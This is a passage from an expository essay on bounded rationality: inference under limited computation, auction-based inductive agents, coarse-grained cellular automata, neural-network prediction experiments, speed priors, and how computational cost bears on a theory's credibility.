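These worst-case results mean that, if the usual conjectures hold, no fast method works for every network, but most of the networks an agent encounters might still be easy. Exact inference is fast, for example, if the arrows form a simple tree. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, note that their hardness result concerns networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. According to Huggins, they also found a fast randomised method that gives relative approximations when no probabilities are extreme. For each value of each variable, the ratio of its highest conditional probability to its lowest must not exceed some polynomial in the size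 of the network. If a symptom's conditional probability ranges from 0.02 to 0.06, the ratio is 3, which is acceptable. In the network for the logical formula, some variables are certain in one case and impossible in another, so the ratio is infinite and the condition fails.

The agent with the missing seed has a network of this difficult kind, made up of 128 coin flips for the seed followed by the generator's deterministic steps. If the generator is secure, as assumed, this network is hard for typical seeds as well as the worst ones. NP-hardness alone would not show that this particular network is hard. The difference between typical and worst cases matters for bounded optimality because it averages over the environments the agent is likely to meet. A program that fails on contrived networks loses little if they almost never come up.

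### When approximating the ideal wastes resources

Cognitive scientists have used similar ideas to explain how people think. In resource-rational analysis, a researcher defines a problem, works out the ideal solution for an agent with unlimited computation, and then looks for the best use of limited time and memory. A resource-rational agent stops computing when further accuracy isn't worth the time and memory it would take. Davis's *Rational representations of uncertainty* reviews several apparent biases that researchers have explained this way. For example, people's estimates tend to stay too close to a number they have just considered. A sampling method behaves like this if it starts from that number and stops early to save computation.

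Davis objects that such studies usually assume that people approximate the Bayesian solution. Approximation can be intractable too, and even when it is tractable, a non-Bayesian heuristic can sometimes do better with the same resources. Suppose the right answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 70 per cent of the time, and nothing the agent observes helps to tell the cases apart. An agent that answers with one sample from the exact Bayesian probabilities is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). If it takes the majority of three samples, it is right about 61 per cent of the time. A rule that always answers "yes" is right 70 per cent of the time and needs no samples.

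Researchers can also underestimate how much computation approximation takes. Some models assume that each sample takes a fixed amount, although generating a good sample may take as much work as the exact calculation. In one of Davis's examples, a program flips a coin and then rolls a three-sided die after heads or a six-sided die after tails. An observer sees that the roll was a 1 and wants to know how the coin landed. If the coin is fair, the exact probability of heads is 2/3. The observer could instead generate a sample by running the program until it rolls a 1 and then looking at the coin, which takes four runs on average. For evidence with a probability of one in a million, each sample would take about a million runs.

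Davis recommends choosing how to represent a problem together with the method of solving it. To predict a shopper's next step, an agent could model the shopper's goals and plans, or it could remember the routes that shoppers usually take. Remembering routes takes less computation, but it won't help predict what the same person does at an airport, whereas knowing that the person likes hamburgers might. Which representation is better depends on the range of tasks the agent will face.

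*Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (Icard, 2018) also starts from a separate standard of rationality for agents with limited computation, rather than from the Bayesian solution, and asks under what conditions a Bayesian agent would meet that standard. Bayesian methods may well meet it in many cases, but this has to be shown, as it would for any other method.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

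An agent usually doesn't know in advance which methods work in its environment. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe how it could find out. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions, and for each it chooses an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. They use "hypothesis" to mean a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for it. Unlike the hypotheses discussed so far, such a program need not assign probabilities to observations.

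The agent also estimates its own reward for each decision, and it counts as rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, it must have good grounds for rejecting any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often. To get these grounds, the agent sometimes follows the hypothesis's recommendation and records the reward minus the promise. The running total of these differences, taken at the times when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, must fall without limit.

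For example, suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure payment of x or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches the promise, so from some point on the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average when the agent tests it, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. To earn what it estimates, the agent must eventually bet when x is below one half and take the payment when x is above one half, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

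The conditions never refer to the reward an unchosen option would have given. This matters when rewards depend on the agent's own program. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1/2, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew the value of both options and always took the higher one would have to choose B exactly when it chooses A, which is impossible. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A almost always, because a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 1/2 is always correct.

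Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction, in a way that recalls the traders of logical induction:

1. Each hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero and receives a small allowance every round.
2. Before each decision, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or the balance of its account if that is lower.
3. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate.
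4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

A hypothesis that promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5 on average loses about 0.4 each time it wins at its full promise. One possible rule gives the ith hypothesis on the list an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. The first hypothesis then receives about 14.4 over a million rounds, enough to cover roughly 36 such losses. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so none is permanently excluded. But the average allowance becomes too small to cause lasting overestimates.

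### Running cost and slow hypotheses

If each hypothesis needs on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs on the order of g(t)·q(t) steps, where q(t) grows without limit but as slowly as the designer likes. The factor q(t) arises because the agent gradually adds hypotheses to the auction. If it adds one each time the number of rounds doubles, it runs only about 20 hypotheses after a million rounds.

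Every agent of this kind needs the extra factor. If the agent ran in on the order of g(t) steps, some hypothesis in the class could compute the agent's choice, promise a reward of 1 and recommend a different option. It would outbid the agent again and again and never be tested. This assumes that the agent keeps facing decisions that have at least two options and for which it estimates a reward below 1. The argument is another version of Putnam's diagonal construction.

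A correct hypothesis that takes more than the allowed number of steps to compute isn't in the class, so it never enters the auction, and the agent doesn't have to justify ignoring it. The agent can still use part of what it implies if a faster hypothesis captures that part. For the weather program that takes a week to run, a faster hypothesis could recommend betting on the result of the quick, rough calculation and promise a little under 0.9.

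The limit on steps is looser than a real deadline, because it ignores constant factors. The slow generator needs ten seconds of computation per bit, so the tth bit takes on the order of t steps. A class that allows that many steps includes the generator, even though the stream produces a bit every second and the generator's answers come too late. Russell and Subramanian's definition uses actual time, so a program that waited for the generator's answers would get no credit for them.

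A correct hypothesis that is fast but hard to find belongs to the class, so the agent must eventually test it, but this can take very long. Suppose the tenth hypothesis on the list would earn 0.9 every time, while another reliably bids and earns 0.6. With the allowance above, the tenth needs about 6 × 10²⁵ rounds before it can bid more than 0.6. With an allowance of 1/(√n·i²), it needs fewer than a thousand, but by then the agent's estimates may have been too high by an average of about 0.1 per round. If the generator with the right seed is number 2¹²⁸ on the list, it needs about 2⁵⁰⁸ rounds before it can bid more than one half, even with the larger allowance.

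### Whether the view gives any guidance

Critics can object that bounded optimality defines a best program without giving a way to find it. Russell and Subramanian do not try to name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer, and a designer, who is also bounded, cannot try every candidate. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that bounded-optimal agents are generally hard to design, and that a designer whose own choices others try to predict can run into the same paradoxes as the agent. Their learning agent avoids the design problem but is guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the limit. They add that no theory could specify how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

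Russell and Subramanian describe cases where the search for the best program is feasible. For the mail sorter, a short calculation finds the best order of routines, even when the designer has to learn the routines from examples. If each learned routine is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the optimum. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that these agents are very simple, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for richer ones. The standard still gives designers a clear way to compare two existing programs, by running both in the relevant environments and seeing which scores higher.

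The objection is stronger when it concerns belief. Russell and Subramanian care mainly about what an agent does, and they leave open whether it thinks at all. If the best program for predicting water levels doesn't use a theory of turbulence, a scientist learns little about whether the theory is true, because it may be missing either because it is false or because it is too slow to compute. In the auction, too, a hypothesis that gives poor advice keeps its standing if its promises are modest. A defender can reply that the standard was meant for choosing programs, and that a separate theory can deal with truth.

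Philosophers disagree about whether standards that depend on an agent's limits can be standards of rationality. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, describes an exchange between Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr argues that such standards rest on convention. People excuse a reasoner for limited memory but not for wishful thinking or a habit of misreading statistics, and she sees no principled reason to draw the line there. Thorstad replies that the fixed features of an agent's cognitive architecture, such as the capacity of its working memory, provide a principled reason. He accepts that what is rational then varies from one agent to another, but on his account no agent is irrational for failing to do something it can't do. If everyone must have perfectly coherent probabilities, a careful planner and a person who relies on horoscopes are both irrational.

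Lopez-Wild looks for a middle way by requiring only that a computer program could, in principle, produce the agent's probabilities. This requirement is the same for every agent and still rules out norms that no actual reasoner could follow. But it does not limit time or memory, so it treats a hypothesis that yields its prediction at once the same as one that takes a century.

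## When a costly theory has a cheap substitute

In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote that physicists knew the laws behind all of chemistry, but that using them exactly led to equations too complicated to solve. He wanted approximate methods that would explain the main features of atoms and molecules without too much computation. Several of the six views depend on how often such methods exist. An agent that gives slow theories little weight, or never runs them, loses little if some faster theory usually predicts nearly as well.

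### Chemistry without the exact equations

Quantum mechanics describes the electrons in a molecule with a wave function, which has a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Benzene has 42 electrons, each with three coordinates. To record its wave function at ten points along every coordinate, a computer would have to store 10¹²⁶ numbers.

A year before Dirac's remark, Douglas Hartree proposed treating each electron as if it moved in the average electric field of the others. Each electron then has its own wave function, and describing all 42 on the same grid takes only 42,000 numbers. In the form it had reached by 1930, the method predicts that removing both electrons from a helium atom takes 77.9 electronvolts of energy, compared with a measured value of 79.0.

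An error of one or two per cent can still ruin a chemical prediction, because the energy of a bond is a small difference between two large totals. The standard version of the method wrongly predicts that a fluorine molecule has more energy than two separate fluorine atoms, which would mean that fluorine gas should fall apart. Later methods correct for the way electrons avoid one another, but take more computation.

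Walter Kohn and his collaborators developed density functional theory in the 1960s. It uses the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. They proved that this density determines the molecule's lowest energy. Nobody knows a practical exact formula for the energy, so chemists use approximate ones, some of them tuned to experiments. On an ordinary computer, they can now predict the shape of a molecule like benzene, the strength of its bonds and the frequencies at which it vibrates. The common formulas are less reliable for other properties, such as how strongly two molecules attract each other at a distance.

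### Processes without shortcuts

Chemists could find substitutes because they did not need the whole wave function. Some processes seem to allow no shortcut to the exact answer, and elementary cellular automata, the family that includes rule 30, provide simple examples. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

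Some of these rules do have shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. After 2²⁰ steps, a little over a million, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells 2²⁰ places to its left and right was 1 at the start, so we can find its value by comparing those two cells instead of simulating every step.

Stephen Wolfram conjectured in the 1980s that many other rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find the state after a million steps is to run the rule for a million steps or do an equally long computation. This definition is loose because it is unclear how to compare running times on different machines. Wolfram also suggested that irreducible processes are common in nature, and that this is why complex systems are so hard to model.

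Even if he is right, physicists may not have to simulate everything. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that this would be necessary only if physicists demanded perfect precision. A physical model is usually correct only down to a certain level of detail, so predictions finer than that are of little interest.

### Grouping cells into blocks

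To test this, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for large-scale versions of all 256 rules. Their method, called coarse-graining, works as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells. Information travels at most one cell per step, so a block and its two neighbours determine what the block will contain N steps later.
2. Give each of the 2ᴺ possible block patterns a label, using fewer labels than there are patterns.
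3. Check whether the labels of three adjacent blocks always determine the middle block's label N steps later. If they do, the labels follow a cellular automaton of their own. If they don't, try other labels or another block size.

When the check succeeds, running the original rule for N·t steps and then labelling the blocks gives exactly the same result as labelling the blocks first and then running the coarse rule for t steps.

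Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells it depends on read 001, 100 or 111. The rule produces patterns that look random. A coarser description groups the cells into blocks of three and labels a block 1 if it reads 111 and 0 otherwise. Three 1s in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. A block is therefore labelled 1 after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were labelled 1 before. Three steps of rule 146 thus change the labels in the same way as one step of rule 128, under which runs of 1s shrink steadily from both ends.

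An agent can use the coarse rule to predict when a long stretch of 1s will disappear, but the rule helps little on a random starting row. Three given cells will all be 1 after ten steps only if 23 particular cells were all 1 at the start, which has a chance of about one in eight million. Ruling out that pattern, one of eight possible, lowers the log loss on the three cells by about 0.19 bits compared with a coin-flip prediction, while the full rule would save all 3 bits.

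Rule 184 has a more informative coarse version. The rule is a simple model of one-lane traffic, where a 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarsen it in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, a fuller account of the same project. They label each pair of cells by the number of cars in it. The resulting three-label rule shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where it is jammed, but not which cell in a pair holds the car.

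### How many rules they could simplify

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these are as complicated as the original. The coarse version of rule 105 is rule 150, which behaves similarly, and the coarse version of rule 90 is rule 90 itself. They found no simple rule with a more complicated coarse version.

The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants made by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether larger blocks would have helped. There are 65,534 ways to assign two labels to blocks of four cells so that both labels occur, and more than four billion for blocks of five.

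Some of the successes provide almost no information. Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, so no program can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. But the pattern 01010 can occur only in its starting row. If we label each block of five cells 1 if it is 01010 and 0 otherwise, every label is 0 from the first coarse step onwards. Ruling out one of 32 patterns shortens the description of five cells by less than 0.05 bits.

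Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in Albert and Culik's automaton, which can imitate every other cellular automaton. It has 14 states per cell, and its rule leaves some cases unspecified. If cells keep their states in those cases, the automaton has a coarse version with four labels that never change. This version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the more complicated activity around them.

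The method can discard details that make no lasting difference. With blocks of 11 cells, rule 146 has 2,048 possible block patterns, and merging patterns eliminates 652 of them without losing anything that affects the long run. The reduction from rule 146 to rule 128 also discards details that do matter. A small change to the starting row can alter the later rows in a complicated way that spreads without limit, while every block keeps its label. An agent that uses rule 128 gives up the ability to predict those differences.

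Coarse versions may be common. About a third of the elementary rules have one with blocks of two cells and two labels. Each block has four possible patterns, so it acts like a cell with four states, yet only about one in 16 million randomly chosen rules for four-state cells has a coarse version. Block rules differ from random ones because a short rule generates them. The table for blocks of four cells takes 16,384 bits, but an 8-bit rule produces all of it. In further trials with random rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that almost every rule has some coarse version once the blocks are large enough. They could not prove the connection between short rules and coarse versions, and the versions they counted include trivial ones like that of rule 110.

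### Neural networks as bounded observers

Israeli and Goldenfeld chose the form of the substitute in advance. Finzi and colleagues instead trained neural networks on data from cellular automata and measured what the networks learned. In one experiment, the networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The automata had already run for 1,000 steps before producing the input rows, so the early effects of a random start had passed. The table shows how much of the final row remained unpredictable (the time-bounded entropy) and how much structure the networks learned (the epiplexity).

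| Rule | Unpredictable part | Structure learned | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Fell quickly, then levelled off |
| 30 | As high as possible | None | Did not fall |
| 54 | Medium | High | Kept falling slowly |

Rule 15 just moves the row one place to the right and swaps 0s and 1s, so 48 steps are the same as a shift of 48 places. The networks learned nothing from rule 30, on which the block method also failed. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide, and networks that learn how these patterns behave can predict part of the result.

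Each of the three rules takes 8 bits to write down, and 3,072 lookups in a small table are enough to run it exactly for 48 steps. The networks used far more arithmetic, but they had to produce the final row directly, and none had more than nine layers to carry out the 48 successive steps. In the earlier experiment on the order of prediction, networks had learned eight steps of rule 30 perfectly. So the 48-step result shows that this kind of network could not learn the computation within its training. It doesn't show that the computation requires a lot of work on every kind of machine.

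### Hidden bits

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid part of the starting row, which made exact prediction take more computation. They ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and left the first h cells out of the networks' input, with h between 0 and 5.

With five hidden cells, there are 32 possible starting rows. A predictor can run all of them forward and, as it sees the final row cell by cell, discard every candidate that got a cell wrong. If the 32 candidates lead to different final rows, its total loss is 5 bits on average, the information needed to pick out one possibility in 32. The networks' losses converged to h bits, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with trying every candidate, although other strategies might need a similar amount. At that rate, an agent with 128 hidden cells in a longer row would be no better off than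 the agent with the missing seed.

The program that generates these data only has to apply the rule and delete some cells. A predictor also needs a method for recovering the deleted cells. The networks' epiplexity rose with the number of cells deleted.

In a third experiment, a predictor could recover the hidden information with little computation. The data were sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, and the probabilities for each symbol depended only on the one before it. The networks were given the table of these probabilities with some of its eight rows missing. A predictor can estimate a missing row by counting what has followed that symbol so far, and each symbol occurs 64 times on average, so the estimates become fairly good. The networks learned to use the rows they had and, later in training, to count for the others, although the program that generated the data does no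 counting. Their epiplexity was highest when only some of the rows were missing, because they then needed both methods.

### Gliders and a compute threshold

An agent that cannot follow every cell may still be able to follow larger patterns. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, a small pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing is in its way, we can calculate its position after four million steps without simulating them. To predict a busy board, an agent needs a catalogue of patterns, their speeds and the results of their collisions. The exact rule can be stated in two sentences for a board of any size, but Finzi and colleagues expect the catalogue to grow without limit as the board gets larger. They have not proved this.

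They tested the idea with rule 54, this time over 64 steps. One set of networks predicted the final row directly. Another set, called looped networks, wrote out every fourth row and used those rows to predict the final one. The intermediate rows counted towards both the computation and the length of the description.

With small budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description. As the budget grew, they predicted better and their epiplexity rose, presumably because they were learning more patterns and more kinds of collision. Beyond a certain budget, the looped networks became the better choice, and the total description length and epiplexity of the best model dropped sharply. The looped networks had probably learned the short exact rule and applied it repeatedly. Below that budget, they probably did not have enough computation to do this.

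In this experiment, the best model switched from one type of network to the other as the budget rose, but no single network changed its method. Finzi and colleagues used each type's performance to infer what it had learned. Looped networks with two, four or eight stages had no advantage over the direct ones, probably because writing out extra rows took more compute than it saved.

### When the longer theory is the better choice

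Scientists and statisticians usually prefer the shorter of two theories that fit the data equally well. Limited computation can reverse this preference. Suppose an agent has a million bits of data and may use at most 2⁴⁰ steps. It compares three theories by adding each theory's length to its log loss on the data:

| Theory | Length in bits | Log loss in bits | Total | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
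| Coin flips | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 | 2²⁰ |
| Catalogue of patterns | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2³⁵ |
| Exact rule | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2⁶⁰ |

An agent without a time limit chooses the exact rule. The bounded agent can't run it, so it does best with the catalogue, which is fifty times as long as the rule and less accurate. With fewer than about 55,500 bits of data, the coin-flip theory would have a lower total than the catalogue.

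In chess, a substitute can be far longer than the theory it replaces. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and a program that plays perfectly by searching every line of play to the end is also short. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, stores tens of millions of learned parameters. A short program produced those parameters through a very long computation. A substitute can therefore be long because it stores the results of earlier computation, and an agent with a correct theory and spare time can use the theory to build such a substitute before it needs one.

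A preference for short descriptions still helps an agent with little data avoid mistaking accidents of a small sample for real patterns. *Parsimonious Inference* (Duersch and Catanach, 2021) develops a Bayesian method that gives less prior weight to theories with longer descriptions. The paper fits degree-20 polynomials to 12 data points. Standard training produced curves that followed the points too closely, while the Bayesian method found much simpler curves in the same family. The preference doesn't help an agent that has plenty of data but too little time, as in the catalogue example.

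Substitutes are also not always longer. Rule 128 takes 8 bits, just like rule 146, plus a short instruction for labelling the blocks. A substitute tends to be short when the agent can ignore most of the detail, and long when the agent tries to reproduce the exact theory's predictions.

### Chaotic systems

An agent that can't predict the exact path of a chaotic system can still learn how often the system visits each region. Suppose we start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). An error in x doubles at each step on average, so if we know the starting value to 30 binary digits, we have almost no idea of x after about 30 steps. Yet for almost every starting value, x spends a third of its time below 1/4, a third between 1/4 and 3/4, and a third above 3/4. If the agent uses these frequencies to predict which quarter of the range x is in, it has an average log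 loss of about 1.92 bits, compared with 2 bits for a uniform guess.

Finzi and colleagues tested a neural network on the Lorenz system, three short equations from a simplified model of convection in air. The network received the starting position with each coordinate rounded to 10 binary digits. It had to predict the first 10 binary digits of each coordinate after a time in which small errors grow by a factor of about 10¹³. A second network made the same prediction without the starting position and did almost equally well, so knowing the start barely helped. The first network still learned a reasonable approximation of the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time. This shape is hard to infer from the equations, and a description of it may be longer than the equations.

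Chaos differs from the other cases because the agent is limited by the precision of its starting position as well as by computation. An agent with unlimited computation would do no better from the same rounded starting position, since the missing digits determine where the system goes. To predict 10 digits of the result, it would need roughly 53 digits of each starting coordinate. The number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast, whereas in the hidden-bit task every extra bit doubled the work. But nobody can measure the starting state of the weather or the planets to 53 binary digits.

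The frequencies become far more useful when a prediction is about an average over many parts. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office room contains about 10²⁵ molecules of air, and each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half of the room, independently of the others, the number in the left half typically differs from half the total by less than one part in a trillion. An agent that can't predict any molecule's path for more than a moment can therefore predict the air pressure very accurately.

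### From artificial systems to nature

The experiments with cellular automata can't show how often a natural process has a substitute that takes less computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld required the coarse rule to agree exactly with the original, which physicists almost never require of their approximations. The 16 rules that failed may have good approximate versions, and some of the 240 that succeeded have coarse versions that predict almost nothing. Counting rules also weights them all equally, and nobody knows which of them, if any, resemble the processes scientists care about.

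The history of science is also a biased sample. Chemistry and the physics of gases became successful sciences partly because researchers found questions they could feasibly answer. Questions without an easily computed substitute theory tend to drop out of textbooks, so such substitutes look more common than they are.

No easily computed substitute can answer every question about a system that, like rule 110, can carry out any computation. Some starting rows make rule 110 run the slow pseudorandom generator, which has no shortcut, and the coarse versions of rule 110 don't help to predict the generator's bits. But somebody would have to construct such a starting row with great care, and an agent might never come across one.

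Finzi and colleagues consider their result for rule 54 unusual, because their larger models could simulate the rule exactly. With natural data and realistic computing budgets, they expect more computation to reveal more structure rather than a sudden simplification. Much shorter programs might model natural data, for instance by simulating the basic laws of physics, but running them would probably take more computation than any physical observer could have. The experimenters knew from the start that an 8-bit rule generated their data, but a scientist with only a growing catalogue of patterns can't tell from it whether a short exact rule generates them, or how much more computation it would take to find out.

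## Whether the cost of running a theory counts against its truth

An agent that cannot run a theory has to get its predictions some other way. Whether the agent should also think the theory less likely to be true is a separate question, and the priors discussed so far differ on it. A speed prior gives a program less probability the longer it takes to run, while in Solomonoff's mixture a program's probability does not depend on its running time.

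### Slow calculations and fast physics

Some people think that the amount of computation a theory requires has no bearing on whether it is true. They regard running time as a fact about whoever does the calculating, and a law as a description of what happens. A person might need several minutes to work out where a thrown ball will land, but the ball follows its path without solving an equation.

Physicists have come to believe theories they could use only in part. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds protons together, dates from 1973, and its central formula fits on one line. It took about 35 years and very large computers to calculate the proton's mass from it to within a few per cent. Physicists were confident of the theory long before then, mainly because simple approximations work well for very energetic collisions.

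A penalty tied to the agent's own computing budget would also be odd, because an agent that believed only the theories it could run would have to change its mind about nature whenever it got a faster computer. Speed priors avoid this by counting steps on a fixed reference machine, but anyone who uses them then has to explain why the number of steps on that machine should affect whether a theory is true.

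Schmidhuber starts from Konrad Zuse's thesis that the universe is the output of a deterministic computation, perhaps on a cellular automaton. If so, Schmidhuber thinks it plausible that the machine running the computation has limited resources. He describes a very short program that computes every computable universe. It spends half its steps on the first program in a list, half of the remaining steps on the next, and so on, so the twentieth gets about one step in a million. It produces the history of our universe as quickly as the fastest program for it, apart from a constant factor, but histories that need more steps still take longer. A talk published by Serious Science defends the speed prior as a reasonable way to turn limits on computing resources into prior probabilities.

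Schmidhuber then assumes that our history is a sample from the speed prior, or from a similar prior that allows for inefficient computation. He derives several physical predictions:

- The universe will not get many times older than it is now. The chance that it lasts 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for n = 10.
- Events that look random, such as the decay of a neutron, come from a fast pseudorandom generator that nobody has discovered yet.
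- Large quantum computers will not work well, because simulating them would take too many steps.

Schmidhuber defends Zuse's thesis, that the universe is computed, on the grounds that no physical evidence contradicts it, which is a weak reason to believe it. Even if the thesis is true, the computing steps that matter are those of the machine that computes the universe. If a fast pseudorandom generator with an unknown seed determined when neutrons decay, that machine could run it with little work, but we still couldn't predict the decays. So the argument gives an agent no reason to disbelieve a theory just because the agent can't use it to make predictions.

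### Quantum computers and hidden generators

Quantum physics seems at first to favour the view that the amount of computation a theory requires is irrelevant to its truth. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, and an exact description of n entangled qubits can require 2ⁿ numbers. Every known method for simulating all such systems on an ordinary computer takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

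The speed prior of Filan and colleagues halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles. Suppose we use it to compare two theories of a machine with 300 qubits. One is standard quantum mechanics, which takes 2³⁰⁰ steps to simulate. The other follows quantum mechanics until the simulation would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, then produces noise. Even if this breakdown takes 100 extra bits to describe, the second theory starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. Schmidhuber's prediction about quantum computers rests on a preference of this kind. Evidence could still reverse the preference. If the machine printed a correct 200-bit answer that anyone could check, and that noise would match with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, standard quantum mechanics would move ahead by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

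Experiments so far count somewhat against the prediction. In 2019 Google reported that a 53-qubit chip had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that Google estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years, but other groups then found much faster ways to do it on ordinary computers. A result that Google reported in 2024 is stronger evidence. When the researchers spread one qubit of information over larger and larger grids of physical qubits, the error rate fell by about half at each increase in size, as the theory of error correction predicts. That chip had about a hundred qubits, far too few to break a cipher like RSA.

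Complete success would not refute every penalty on running time, however. If we count steps on a quantum computer instead of an ordinary one, quantum mechanics takes little computation. The choice of reference machine changes a program's length by at most a constant, but it may change running time exponentially, though nobody has proved that it does. A defender of the penalty therefore has to decide what kind of machine computes the universe, and the main evidence about that comes from physics itself.

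Hugh Everett's many-worlds quantum mechanics shows that a theory with a short program can take a very long time to run. It holds that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the world. Schmidhuber cites it as a theory that people accept because it is simple, although most of the branches will never be observable. But a program that computed all the branches would take an enormous number of steps. Schmidhuber suggests that we are more likely to find ourselves in a branch that a short and fast program can compute.

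The randomness of quantum events is harder to use as evidence. In 1964 John Bell proved that particles that merely carry instructions can't reproduce all the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts. In a game that illustrates this, two players in separate rooms each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win if their answers agree, except that when both receive a 1, their answers must differ. With instructions agreed in advance they can win at most 75 per cent of the time, but with entangled particles they can win about 85 per cent. Experiments confirm such correlations, so a hidden generator would have to coordinate distant events. Schmidhuber accepts this and suggests looking for nonlocal regularities in the results.

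He also admits that his prediction might be impossible to refute within any fixed time, since failing to find a good generator is only weak evidence that none exists. One physicist might believe that neutrons decay by pure chance and another that a secure generator determines every decay. They would believe different things about the world but make the same forecasts, so the difference would be of no practical use to either of them.

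### Accepting a theory without believing it

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen distinguished believing a theory from accepting it. Believing a theory means thinking it is true, while accepting it means believing only that it is right about everything observable and committing oneself to working with it. Van Fraassen counts simplicity and convenience among a theory's pragmatic virtues, which are reasons to use it whether or not it is true. By the same reasoning, if a theory takes a lot of computation to run, that is a reason to use it less.

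The distinction doesn't quite cover a bounded agent's situation. Engineers plan spacecraft routes mostly with Newton's mechanics, although they know it gets Mercury's orbit wrong, so they use the theory without accepting it in van Fraassen's sense. An agent may also believe a theory it can't run. A bounded agent therefore needs both a credence, the probability it assigns to the theory being true, and a separate judgement about when the theory is worth using.

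The amount of computation a theory requires can still affect how an agent reads its evidence. If a derivation has a thousand steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.999, the probability that the derivation is correct is about 0.37. When a prediction from such a derivation fails, the agent should suspect its own calculation before it gives up the theory. The risk of error makes the agent uncertain about what the theory implies, but gives it no reason to lower the theory's probability before testing it.

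### An illustration with two hypotheses

The numbers here are invented for illustration. An agent considers two hypotheses about a stream of bits. H1 is easy to run. For each bit it names a value, which it gives a probability of 0.9, independently of the other bits. H2 is a deterministic program that the agent can't run, so the agent puts in 0.5 as its estimate of what H2 would say. Its credences are 0.3 for H1 and 0.7 for H2, and its forecast for the value that H1 names is therefore

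0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

Now suppose that H1 names the right value nine times in ten. Its average gain over H2 is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits per observation.

After 20 observations, 18 of which match H1's favoured value, H1 has gained about 10.6 bits, a factor of nearly 1,600. The agent's credence in H1 rises from 0.3 to above 0.99, even if H2 is exactly true and would have predicted all 20 observations correctly. An agent able to run H2 would have ended with a credence above 0.999 in H2.

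The mistake is multiplying 0.5 by itself 20 times. One half is a fair expression of ignorance about a single bit, but the product treats H2's outputs as 20 unrelated coin flips, which gives the whole sequence a probability of about one in a million. The agent doesn't know that H2's outputs are patternless. H1 might be a rough summary of what H2 implies, as a gas law summarises the motion of molecules. In that case, we should expect H1 to succeed if H2 is true, so H1's successes should count for H2 too.

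Suppose that, given H2, the agent assigns this possibility a probability of 0.4 and treats H2's outputs as coin flips if it doesn't hold. Its estimate for the 20 bits under H2 is then 0.4 times the probability H1 assigns them, plus 0.6 times 2⁻²⁰. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| How the agent treats H2 | Credence in H2 after 20 bits | Probability of H1's favoured value next |
|---|---|---|
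| As separate coin flips | 0.0015 | 0.90 |
| With a 0.4 chance that H1 summarises it | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| As certainly summarised by H1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The forecasts are practically the same, so an agent that only wants to predict the next bit has little reason to care which method it uses. But the credences differ by a factor of several hundred, which would matter if the agent were deciding whether to build a computer that can run H2.

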